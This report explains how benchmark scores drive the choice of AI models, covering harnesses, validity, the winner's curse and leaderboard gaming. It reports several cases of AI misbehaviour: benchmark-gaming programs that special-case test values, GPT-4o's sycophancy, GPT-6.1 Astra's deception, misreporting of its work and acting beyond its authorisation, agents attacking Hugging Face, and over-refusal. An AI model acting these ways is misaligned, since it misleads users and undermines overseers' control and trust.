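# What benchmark-based selection of AI models rewards and what it misses

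## What a benchmark is and how a score becomes a choice

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) trace the word to land surveying, where a groove in a surface served as a reference point for measuring heights. They note that developers may run benchmarks regularly while they build a model, because the tests are cheap and quick, and that the scores then play a central part in releasing and marketing it. The European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk".

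Benchmark scores affected AI funding long before chatbots. In 1987, state-of-the-art AI did no better than simple statistical methods on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's first speech-to-text benchmark, and the poor result helped dry up funding. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and the field revived. John Pavlus recounts both episodes in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

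### One question, from prompt to decision

How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, print this question as an example from their benchmark, usually called MMLU. The answer key, the stored list of correct answers, has B. (Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, the tempting mistake, because both ends of the list count.)

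The researchers put such a question to a model in a prompt that began with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, continued with up to five solved examples and the question itself, and ended with the word "Answer:". A language model responds to a prompt by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the most probable one as the model's answer. If that was B, the model earned a point. Under this procedure a model cannot leave a question unanswered, because some letter always has the highest probability.

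Testers now more often let the model write freely. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a developer's documentation for a test of difficult science questions, describes a scorer that removes the model's reasoning, searches the rest for a phrase such as "Answer: B" and compares the letter with the answer key. A reply without a letter scores zero, which has led to a long dispute over whether such marking rewards guessing.

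The points are then averaged. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Unanswered questions count as failures, so a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and skips 30 has an accuracy of 60%. MMLU has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%, while random guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy by subject ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry.

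A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their average benchmark scores. Many leaderboards also average across several tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company combines nine tests into one index (version 5.0.1), giving a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. A ten-point gain on a test with a weight of 10% raises the index by one point. None of the nine tests is multiple choice. Models edit software, work through office files or write out an answer, and test programs or other language models do much of the marking. The steps are still the same as for the question about the list. The 14,079 answers are reduced to a position in a table, and a buyer chooses the top model or a developer releases the version that beat the last one.

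That position also depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory during a test. The script that wrote "Answer:" and read off the letter is a simple harness. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* shows how much the harness can matter. In 2023 the company, which ran that leaderboard, tested the same models on MMLU with three harnesses.

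| Model | Original MMLU code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

Falcon-40B is last of the three in two columns and first in the third. The prompts differed by a few words, but the harnesses differed more in how they read the answer. The original code compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM took the model's most probable token, so a model scored zero if that token was a stray word such as "Zygote", even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their version to match the original. The general problem remains. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks itself, says that testers often do not report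 the prompt or the temperature (the setting for randomness) they used.

### Whether the test measures what its name promises

Even a carefully run test can give a misleading picture of a model. One reason is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. A model trained on a web page that contains the question about the list and its answer can choose B without counting anything. MMLU was exposed to this problem from the start because students collected its questions from freely available online sources.

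Accuracy also leaves out how sure the model was, so two models can get the same score even if only one's confidence helps users spot likely mistakes. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

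The broadest concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not show that a model can handle large ones.

Their paper systematically reviews how well benchmark designers attend to this. The team began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model screened out the plainly irrelevant ones, leaving 522 for 29 expert reviewers to read, and 445 benchmarks remained after that review. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, though 47.8% of the definitions concerned a contested notion such as "harmlessness". In 53.4% of the articles, there was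 evidence that the test measured its target. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and without those a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead is due to chance. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These figures describe only what authors wrote down, and a test can be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is. The coding also involved judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. It therefore establishes that, for about half of all benchmarks, anyone choosing a model by its score has to trust that the score reflects quality, but not that half of all benchmarks are invalid.

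In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks with the same stated subject rank models alike and whether those with different subjects rank them differently. Ability tests with different subjects mostly did not rank models differently. Rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. A statistical model with a single ability behind both kinds of test also predicted individual answers almost as well as one with two.

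One of their cases is a benchmark called BBQ, which developers often report as their only test of social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may drive results on many tests, and that their analysis does not remove its influence. That could explain why knowledge and reasoning look alike here even if they are different. Either way, the two scores do little to help a buyer tell the models apart.

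### Selection, optimisation and the ground between them

Selection means choosing among existing models or versions by their scores, while optimisation means changing a model, through training or design, to raise its score. A hospital that compares five finished models and buys the one with the highest score is selecting, without changing any of them. A developer who sees a poor result in mathematics and adds practice problems to the training data is optimising. Selection is limited to the models already available, but optimisation can produce a model unlike any of them, including one that does well on the test and badly on all closely related tasks.

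This distinction weakens when selection is repeated. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, keeps the one that scores best, makes ten variants of it and again keeps the best. The developer never trains on the test, but each winner is chosen partly for features that happen to suit those particular questions, and the next generation inherits them. After enough rounds, the test has shaped the model much as training on it would have.

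*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports an experiment of almost exactly this form. A language model proposed small programs for graphics chips, and a loop kept a new program only if it scored higher than the current one on a set of test configurations. The researchers then scored the results on a configuration that had not been used in the search. Some of the programs checked for the specific values in the test and ran highly tuned code for those values but slow or incorrect code for all others, though the loop included no instruction to do this. In the paper's mathematical model, the inflation of the score grows with the square root of k/N, where k is the number of rounds and N is the size of the test pool, so quadrupling the rounds doubles the inflation.

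On that reasoning, benchmarks that a whole field has reused for years ought to be worthless, and they are not. Researchers built fresh test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image benchmarks, by imitating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the first and 11–14% on the second, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old images and the new. Models that had improved on the old set had largely improved on the new one as well, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which also cites a survey of many machine-learning competitions that found little serious overfitting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared tests whose results leading developers publish with tests whose results they do not. Estimated ability was only 0.12 units higher on the published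 ones, on the paper's own scale, a gap the paper calls small. (Publishing a score is a loose sign of having worked towards it, so the comparison may understate the effect.)

However, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes deliberate attacks that used only leaderboard feedback. The attackers submitted random rules for sending each question to one of two language models, then combined the rules by majority vote. This could produce entries that came first on the test set but not on held-out questions. The attacks show that such false winners are possible, but not that they are common. Overall, the evidence suggests that occasional reuse of a test set by many independent teams does modest harm, while fast automated loops that can vary the candidates widely can do a great deal of harm.

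The usual precaution is to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. MMLU came with 1,540 separate questions for tuning. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a starting point using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. It lists failure to separate the two sets among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities.

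### What happens to qualities the test does not score

Four qualities matter most in disputes about benchmarks. Recall is answering from what the model absorbed in training. GPT-3 could complete the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations by recall, but then gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. Cautious reasoning includes checking each step, stating how sure the model is, and abstaining when it is not sure enough. Originality is giving a valid answer that is not already known, such as a new proof. The capacities relevant to safety are harmful abilities, such as breaking into computer systems; dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do; and reliability, meaning whether it performs as well on the hundredth attempt as on the first.

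When people choose by a score that leaves out one of these qualities, that quality may improve with the score, be left to chance, or get worse. The outcome depends on how the quality and the score vary together among the candidates, a relation that has an exact formula.

Choosing a model by one benchmark can select for another quality, fail to select for it, or select against it, and the results of Desai and colleagues include an example of each. Someone who picks the model with the best knowledge score will tend to get a good reasoner too, because the rankings agree. Someone who picks by one test of bias may learn almost nothing about how the model would do on another, since the correlations between such tests are often near zero. Someone who picks the model that most reliably refuses harmful requests will tend to get one that also refuses harmless requests, because models that score well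 on refusal tests tend to score badly on tests of over-refusal. Critics of benchmarks often confuse failing to select for a quality with selecting against it. The correlations come from 53 models of very different sizes, however, and may be quite different among three models near the top of a leaderboard that a buyer is comparing.

One question about choosing AI by benchmark is whether the tests select against cautious or original reasoning. Showing that they do requires evidence that a cautious or original model scores lower than a comparable rival, not just that a test gives no credit for caution or new ideas. An answer key also cannot include an answer nobody has found yet, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated marking draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can mark.

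Another question is how developers, buyers and regulators use the scores. This includes whether they choose once among finished models or so often during development that the choosing amounts to optimisation, and what changes when a score becomes a pass mark for approval. The last question, one of construct validity, is whether tests labelled as safety tests measure harmful abilities, dispositions and reliability, or mostly measure general ability again.

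## How developers and buyers choose models by their scores

Developers use benchmark scores to compare training methods, choose which saved version of a model to keep and decide whether to release it. They then publish the scores in the release announcement. Customers can use the scores to choose a model, and so can routers, which are programs that send each request to one of several models. Scores matter much more for some of these decisions than for others, and outsiders can observe only a few of these decisions.

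### Choosing during development

A developer can test whether a new mixture of training data helps by training two small models that differ only in their data and running both on the same benchmarks. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data, network designs and algorithms. The team includes OpenAI researchers, who are well placed to know this, but they did not measure it.

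Comparing methods by accuracy alone can mislead developers. In one experiment, four leading models answered each factual question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. False answers fell, but so did accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

Developers also use scores to choose among copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The last copy is not always the best, because one ability can improve while another declines. Suppose one copy gets 71% on coding and 62% on mathematics, and the next gets 73% and 60%. Both average 66.5%, so the choice depends on how much weight the developer gives to coding. Companies seldom publish the scores of the copies they discard, so it is not known how often they choose by score alone.

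### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model available through ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode.

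OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI combined several changes in one model, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In reinforcement learning, reward signals rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

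The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. The offline evaluations, which use stored sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

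OpenAI's expert testers also talked with the model. They did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update that had tested well because some staff felt vaguely uneasy about it. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours.

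The offline tests did not measure sycophancy, so they did not select against it. The A/B test may have selected for it, since people can prefer a model that agrees with them. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If those clicks favoured flattery in training, they would have favoured it in the test too, and a good result would have been weak evidence that the update was sound. This is an inference, because OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

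The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests outweigh the experts' impressions. OpenAI did give the tests more weight, but it is less clear that the company should have known better at the time. Testers may also have felt that something was slightly off before many launches that went well, and OpenAI has not said how often that happened.

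OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception mostly to track progress. It changed its rules and promised to treat hallucination and deception, along with unreliability and personality problems, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It also promised to act on staff impressions even when the A/B test results looked good.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a launch over deception and related failures. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, as a model that could carry out long tasks with less human help. On 28 September it said that it had shelved the release because the model had not met its standards in internal safety and alignment tests. (Alignment tests examine whether a model does what its developer and users intend.)

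Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when doing so could create safety risks.

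Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. This improvement and the failures may be connected, since an agent that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its instructions, but the press reports do not establish this. Jain spoke of a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

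It is hard to judge how far the test results alone drove OpenAI's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Accounts by Rai and NDTV Profit, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, all draw on the Wall Street Journal, and none gives a score or a pass mark. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) gives the same reason, a failure to meet safety standards, citing the New York Times.

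OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, it had paused training of its most advanced models, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. A company in that position might have shelved a model it would have released a year earlier with the same results.

OpenAI withheld the version that failed the tests, but Asianet Newsable reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions in the GPT-6 series. Less than two months later, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which put it in second place on the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

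In both cases OpenAI had good results on some measures and bad signs on others. It gave more weight to the good results in 2025, when the bad signs were impressions that no test backed up. In 2026 the bad signs came from the kind of test that OpenAI had promised to let block a launch, and it weighed them more heavily than gains in persistence. Two launches at one company can't show how developers in general decide.

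### How a composite index produces a ranking

A developer announcing a model chooses which scores to show. With an index run by an outside company, that company instead chooses which tests to include and how much each one counts. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows how much depends on those choices. The table lists its nine tests with the leaders that Artificial Analysis (2026) named when it launched version 5 on 27 October.

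| Test | What the model does | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Works through multi-week office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automates tasks across simulated business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions on long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
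| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes technical tasks by typed commands | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific research tasks by typed commands | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2 | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard expert questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

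The writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general knowledge. The four scores average about 26, and Raschka lists the official total as 26.0. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell that the model scored about three times as high on knowledge work as on science.

Some tests don't produce a percentage. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis has language models compare pairs of submissions, then combines the results with marks for meeting set criteria to produce an Elo rating, a scale first used for chess players. To fit the rating into the index, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. It would add 1.5 points if the company divided by 1,000 instead.

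The models that judge the submissions come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also have models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of three to reduce any bias a judge may have towards its own family of models.

Other scoring rules determine which failures lower a model's score most. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets partial credit for an unfinished task but no credit if it breaks one of the task's rules. On GDP.pdf, an attempt gets no credit unless it meets every criterion for the document. AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the index for accuracy and 5% for avoiding false answers.

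Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first on its index in August, with a score of 63. The model's score fell to 51 in September because the company had introduced harder tests. Such changes are partly meant to distinguish the leading models from one another. Version 4.2 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 4 September, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because leading models were close to its maximum score. The company also wanted more realistic tasks and more private questions, which developers cannot train on. Private tests and answers made up 20% of the index's weight before that release and 60% in version 5. All nine tests in version 5 were added or revised in September or October.

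These changes affected the order at the top. Under version 4.2, Claude Fable 5.1 led and GPT-6 Astra came second. Later in September, Artificial Analysis replaced two of the tests in version 4.3, and the two models tied at 53. Astra's lead of seven percentage points on one of the replacements, Terminal-Bench 4.0, contributed 0.7 of an index point. Under version 5, Astra scored 57, ahead of Fable 5.1, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, came first with 58. A customer comparing Fable 5.1 and Astra would have seen three different results in under eight weeks.

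Version 5 had a larger effect on open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The gap between the best of them and the overall leader grew from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 points. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weights model, although its developer had not yet released the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. That test counts for 15% of the overall score, so the difference accounts for 3.75 points of the gap. On FrontierCode, no open-weights model scored above 28%, against 46% for Opus 5.5, which accounts for at least another 2.7 points. More than half of the gap therefore comes from these two tests, which the previous version did not include.

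The wider gap may still be real. The new tests may reveal weaknesses that the old ones missed, and some of the old ones may have been easier for developers to prepare for. Preparation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because one of the widest gaps is on HLE-Diamond, whose questions are public. But a buyer who needs an agent for technical work on the command line would find Kimi K3.1 Pro at the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%.

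Artificial Analysis warns that its index may not apply directly to every use, but claims that no other metric combines test results more usefully. Developers have reason to care which tests Artificial Analysis picks. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but well understood, and that it is harder to know which scores are worth raising.

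### What customers can choose by

A high-scoring model can be of little use to a customer if it costs too much or isn't for sale. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the index by four points but was unavailable, so Artificial Analysis (2026) named Claude Opus 4.8 the best available model. The company also began publishing the average cost and time per task, dividing the totals for a full run of the index by the number of tasks.

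Cost per task can change which model looks best. On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 per task, GPT-6 Astra 57 at $6.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55 at $1.27. The leader scored three points higher than the third-place model but cost about eight times as much. On version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same score, but Fable cost $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26.

A model's score also depends on its settings. Developers let users choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning, and the published rank is usually for the highest setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort. At its lowest setting, which cost $0.98 per task, it scored 35, one point below Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. A company that picks Opus 5.5 for its rank and then lowers the effort to save money is using a model with a much lower score.

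An automatic router can choose a model by score and price alone. Suppose a router considers the three version 5 leaders and picks the cheapest one that scores at least 55 on the index. It will send the work to GPT-6.1 Sol for $1.27 per task. If its owner raises the minimum to 56, it will choose GPT-6 Astra for $6.24 per task, almost five times as much. More elaborate routers predict which model will do best on each request, and their choices depend on the examples their designers used to build them.

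Other rankings can put different models first. Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranked Gemini 4 Argon first in the week of 5–11 October 2026, with a rating of 1,525 against 1,507 for Claude Opus 5.5. The figures come from *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. By the usual Elo formula, an 18-point lead means Gemini would win about 53 of 100 votes against Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra was not in Arena's overall top ten, although it came second on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index two weeks later. IT之家 notes that Arena's votes reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability, and the GPT-4o update showed that the two can differ.

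Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for individual professions, which weight abilities by how often they appear in each profession's work. In its finance and accounting index, multi-step office tasks make up 30% of the weight and business knowledge makes up 25%. An accounting firm can learn more from this index than from an overall rank that includes research-level physics, but the index still doesn't test models on the firm's own tasks.

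A firm has to run a trial on its own documents to learn how well a model handles its work. A trial of 50 tasks is too small to reliably distinguish two models whose true success rates differ by three percentage points, but it can show that a model keeps misreading the firm's spreadsheets, or that a cheaper one does the job well enough.

Customers can compare models by published scores, votes and prices, but this information does not show how they actually choose. Some may use a leaderboard only to draw up a shortlist and then decide by price, speed or an existing contract, while others may simply buy the top-ranked model. To find out how many do each, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of buyers which models they considered, what trials they ran and what settled the choice.

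## What happens when the highest scorer is picked

A model that tops a benchmark has usually had some luck, so its score tends to overstate how good it is. The questions on any test are a sample of those its designers could have asked, and a model may do better on that sample than it would on similar questions. Picking the highest scorer favors models that got lucky in this way. This effect is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

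### Ten equally good models

Suppose ten models would each answer 80% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and a tester gives them 500 such questions. The standard error, the typical gap between a model's score and its true accuracy, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, above the true accuracy of 80%. The top-scoring model is no better than the other nine, and its expected score on 500 new questions is 80%.

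In practice the models answer the same questions, so their errors are not independent. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, so only luck that differs between models can decide which one wins. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' results, the expected top score falls to about 81.9%. If all ten models failed on exactly the same questions, they would tie and there would be no winner's curse.

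The curse also shrinks when one model is clearly better than the rest. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated many contests between two models on 500 tasks. When the true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43.4% of the time, and the winner's score was on average 1.2 points too high. When the rates were 50% and 60%, the expected overstatement was less than a hundredth of a point. Without other information, the top scorer is still the best bet, but when scores are close, picking it is only slightly better than choosing at random.

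### How much luck there is on real leaderboards

Xu and colleagues also estimated the winner's curse on public leaderboards. Their main case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks from 12 code repositories. In February 2026 its leaderboard had 173 entries, each a model combined with a harness, and two tied for first place at 79.2%.

The researchers could not test all 173 entries on a fresh set of 500 tasks, so they simulated one with the m-out-of-N bootstrap. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries on that draw, and compared the winner's score on the draw with its score on all 500 tasks. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and multiplied it by 0.73, the square root of 268/500, because scores on a larger test are less noisy. They drew fewer than 500 tasks each time because small gaps on the real leaderboard may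 be luck, and a full-sized draw would treat them too much like real differences. Each draw kept all the entries' results on a task together, to account for the entries being tested on the same tasks.

By this estimate, the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high, and correcting them gives 78.3%. The excess is smaller than the 2.8 points in the example of ten equal models, even though there were 173 entries. This is partly because the entries share their tasks and partly because most are too far behind to win by luck.

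The order at the top is much less certain than the scores. The third-placed entry trailed the two leaders by 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500. The leaders had estimated chances of 30.5% and 29.0% of finishing first, and the third entry had 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put entries whose plausible ranks overlap into one tier. The top tier had 13 entries when they used ranges covering 80% of each entry's simulated ranks, and 29 when they used 99%. They also found that the top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

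They applied the same method to 14 benchmarks, including these six:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Leader's score | Corrected score | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 of 208 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 of 14 |
| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
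| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |

The correction was more than one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and it was largest on the two with 50 tasks. Only two of the 14 benchmarks had a single entry in the top tier. A designer needs about four times as many tasks to halve the expected inflation.

To check the method, the researchers split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Winners' scores differed between the halves by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. Half-sized tests exaggerate the problem because they are noisier than full ones. The estimates are also rough. The correction for SWE-bench Verified was 1.12 to 1.20 points in the paper's robustness checks instead of 0.9, and the method can subtract too much from a leader that is truly far ahead. It corrects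 only for luck in the choice of tasks, but contamination and the way a tester runs the model can also inflate a score.

### How the test set-up changes a score

Three of the top seven entries on SWE-bench Verified used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, with different harnesses. Two of them scored 79.2%, including one that ran at medium reasoning effort. The third scored 76.8%, although it ran at high effort.

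Changing the harness can shift a score by more than ten times the correction for luck. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness alone changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Scores in Epoch AI's own tests also improved significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness along with the computer environments for the tasks and the limits on how much a model could write. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now shows only results from the new version by default.

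On simpler tests, the prompt and settings matter less. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same setup varied about as much.

With open models, the largest differences came from the companies that host them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports from Epoch AI's chart that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short, and others rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted a failed request as a wrong answer, though it normally removes such errors from its regular published scores.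 The gap therefore reflects the hosts' service more than the model, although customers of the worse hosts do get that service.

Developers could in principle exploit all this to inflate the scores they announce. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. GPT-5's published score, for example, was 85.7%, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. This is good evidence against large exaggeration on that test, but the standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison could easily miss inflation of one or two points.

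Scores are harder to compare on tests that depend on a harness. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* examined a chart of SWE-bench Verified scores in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that only two of the scores were comparable with each other. A developer who adapts the harness to its own model gains an advantage that, unlike luck in the choice of questions, doesn't disappear on a longer test.

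### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also improve its chance of a lucky score by entering a leaderboard many times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data from two million comparisons on the voting site Arena. It found that some developers privately tested several unreleased versions and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Google tested ten from January to March of that year, and the researchers found no academic laboratory that tested any.

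They then tried it themselves by entering two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B on the leaderboard. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the copies' scores were within each other's margins of error and showed only the expected noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by entering many copies and keeping the highest score. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. Arena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is compatible with the 21-point figure because scores based on more votes are less noisy.

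The simulations in the paper are weaker evidence. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions' scores would vary, not on Arena's data. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena and had questioned how often the site showed Cohere's models to voters. Arena was defending its own leaderboard.

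Arena's better argument was that votes keep arriving after a model's release. The luck that inflated a score doesn't carry over to new votes, so the score drifts back towards its true value. In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, published a policy that treats such a score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The policy still lets developers test several versions and learn the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked that developers be made to publish the scores of versions they discard, but the policy does not require this. Willison had complained that Arena's first response to the paper ignored this problem. He wrote that publishing only the winner's score encourages developers to game the ranking and hides how well they are doing at building useful models.

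New votes can remove the luck from a score, but not the effect of choosing among versions that really differ. If voters prefer one of the 27 versions, the developer will release that one, and its high score will last. Arena sees this as the leaderboard working as intended to find the best model. This benefits customers whose preferences match the voters'. A company that may retake a certification test until it passes can also gain from both luck and real differences.

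### What happens to a quality that nobody scored

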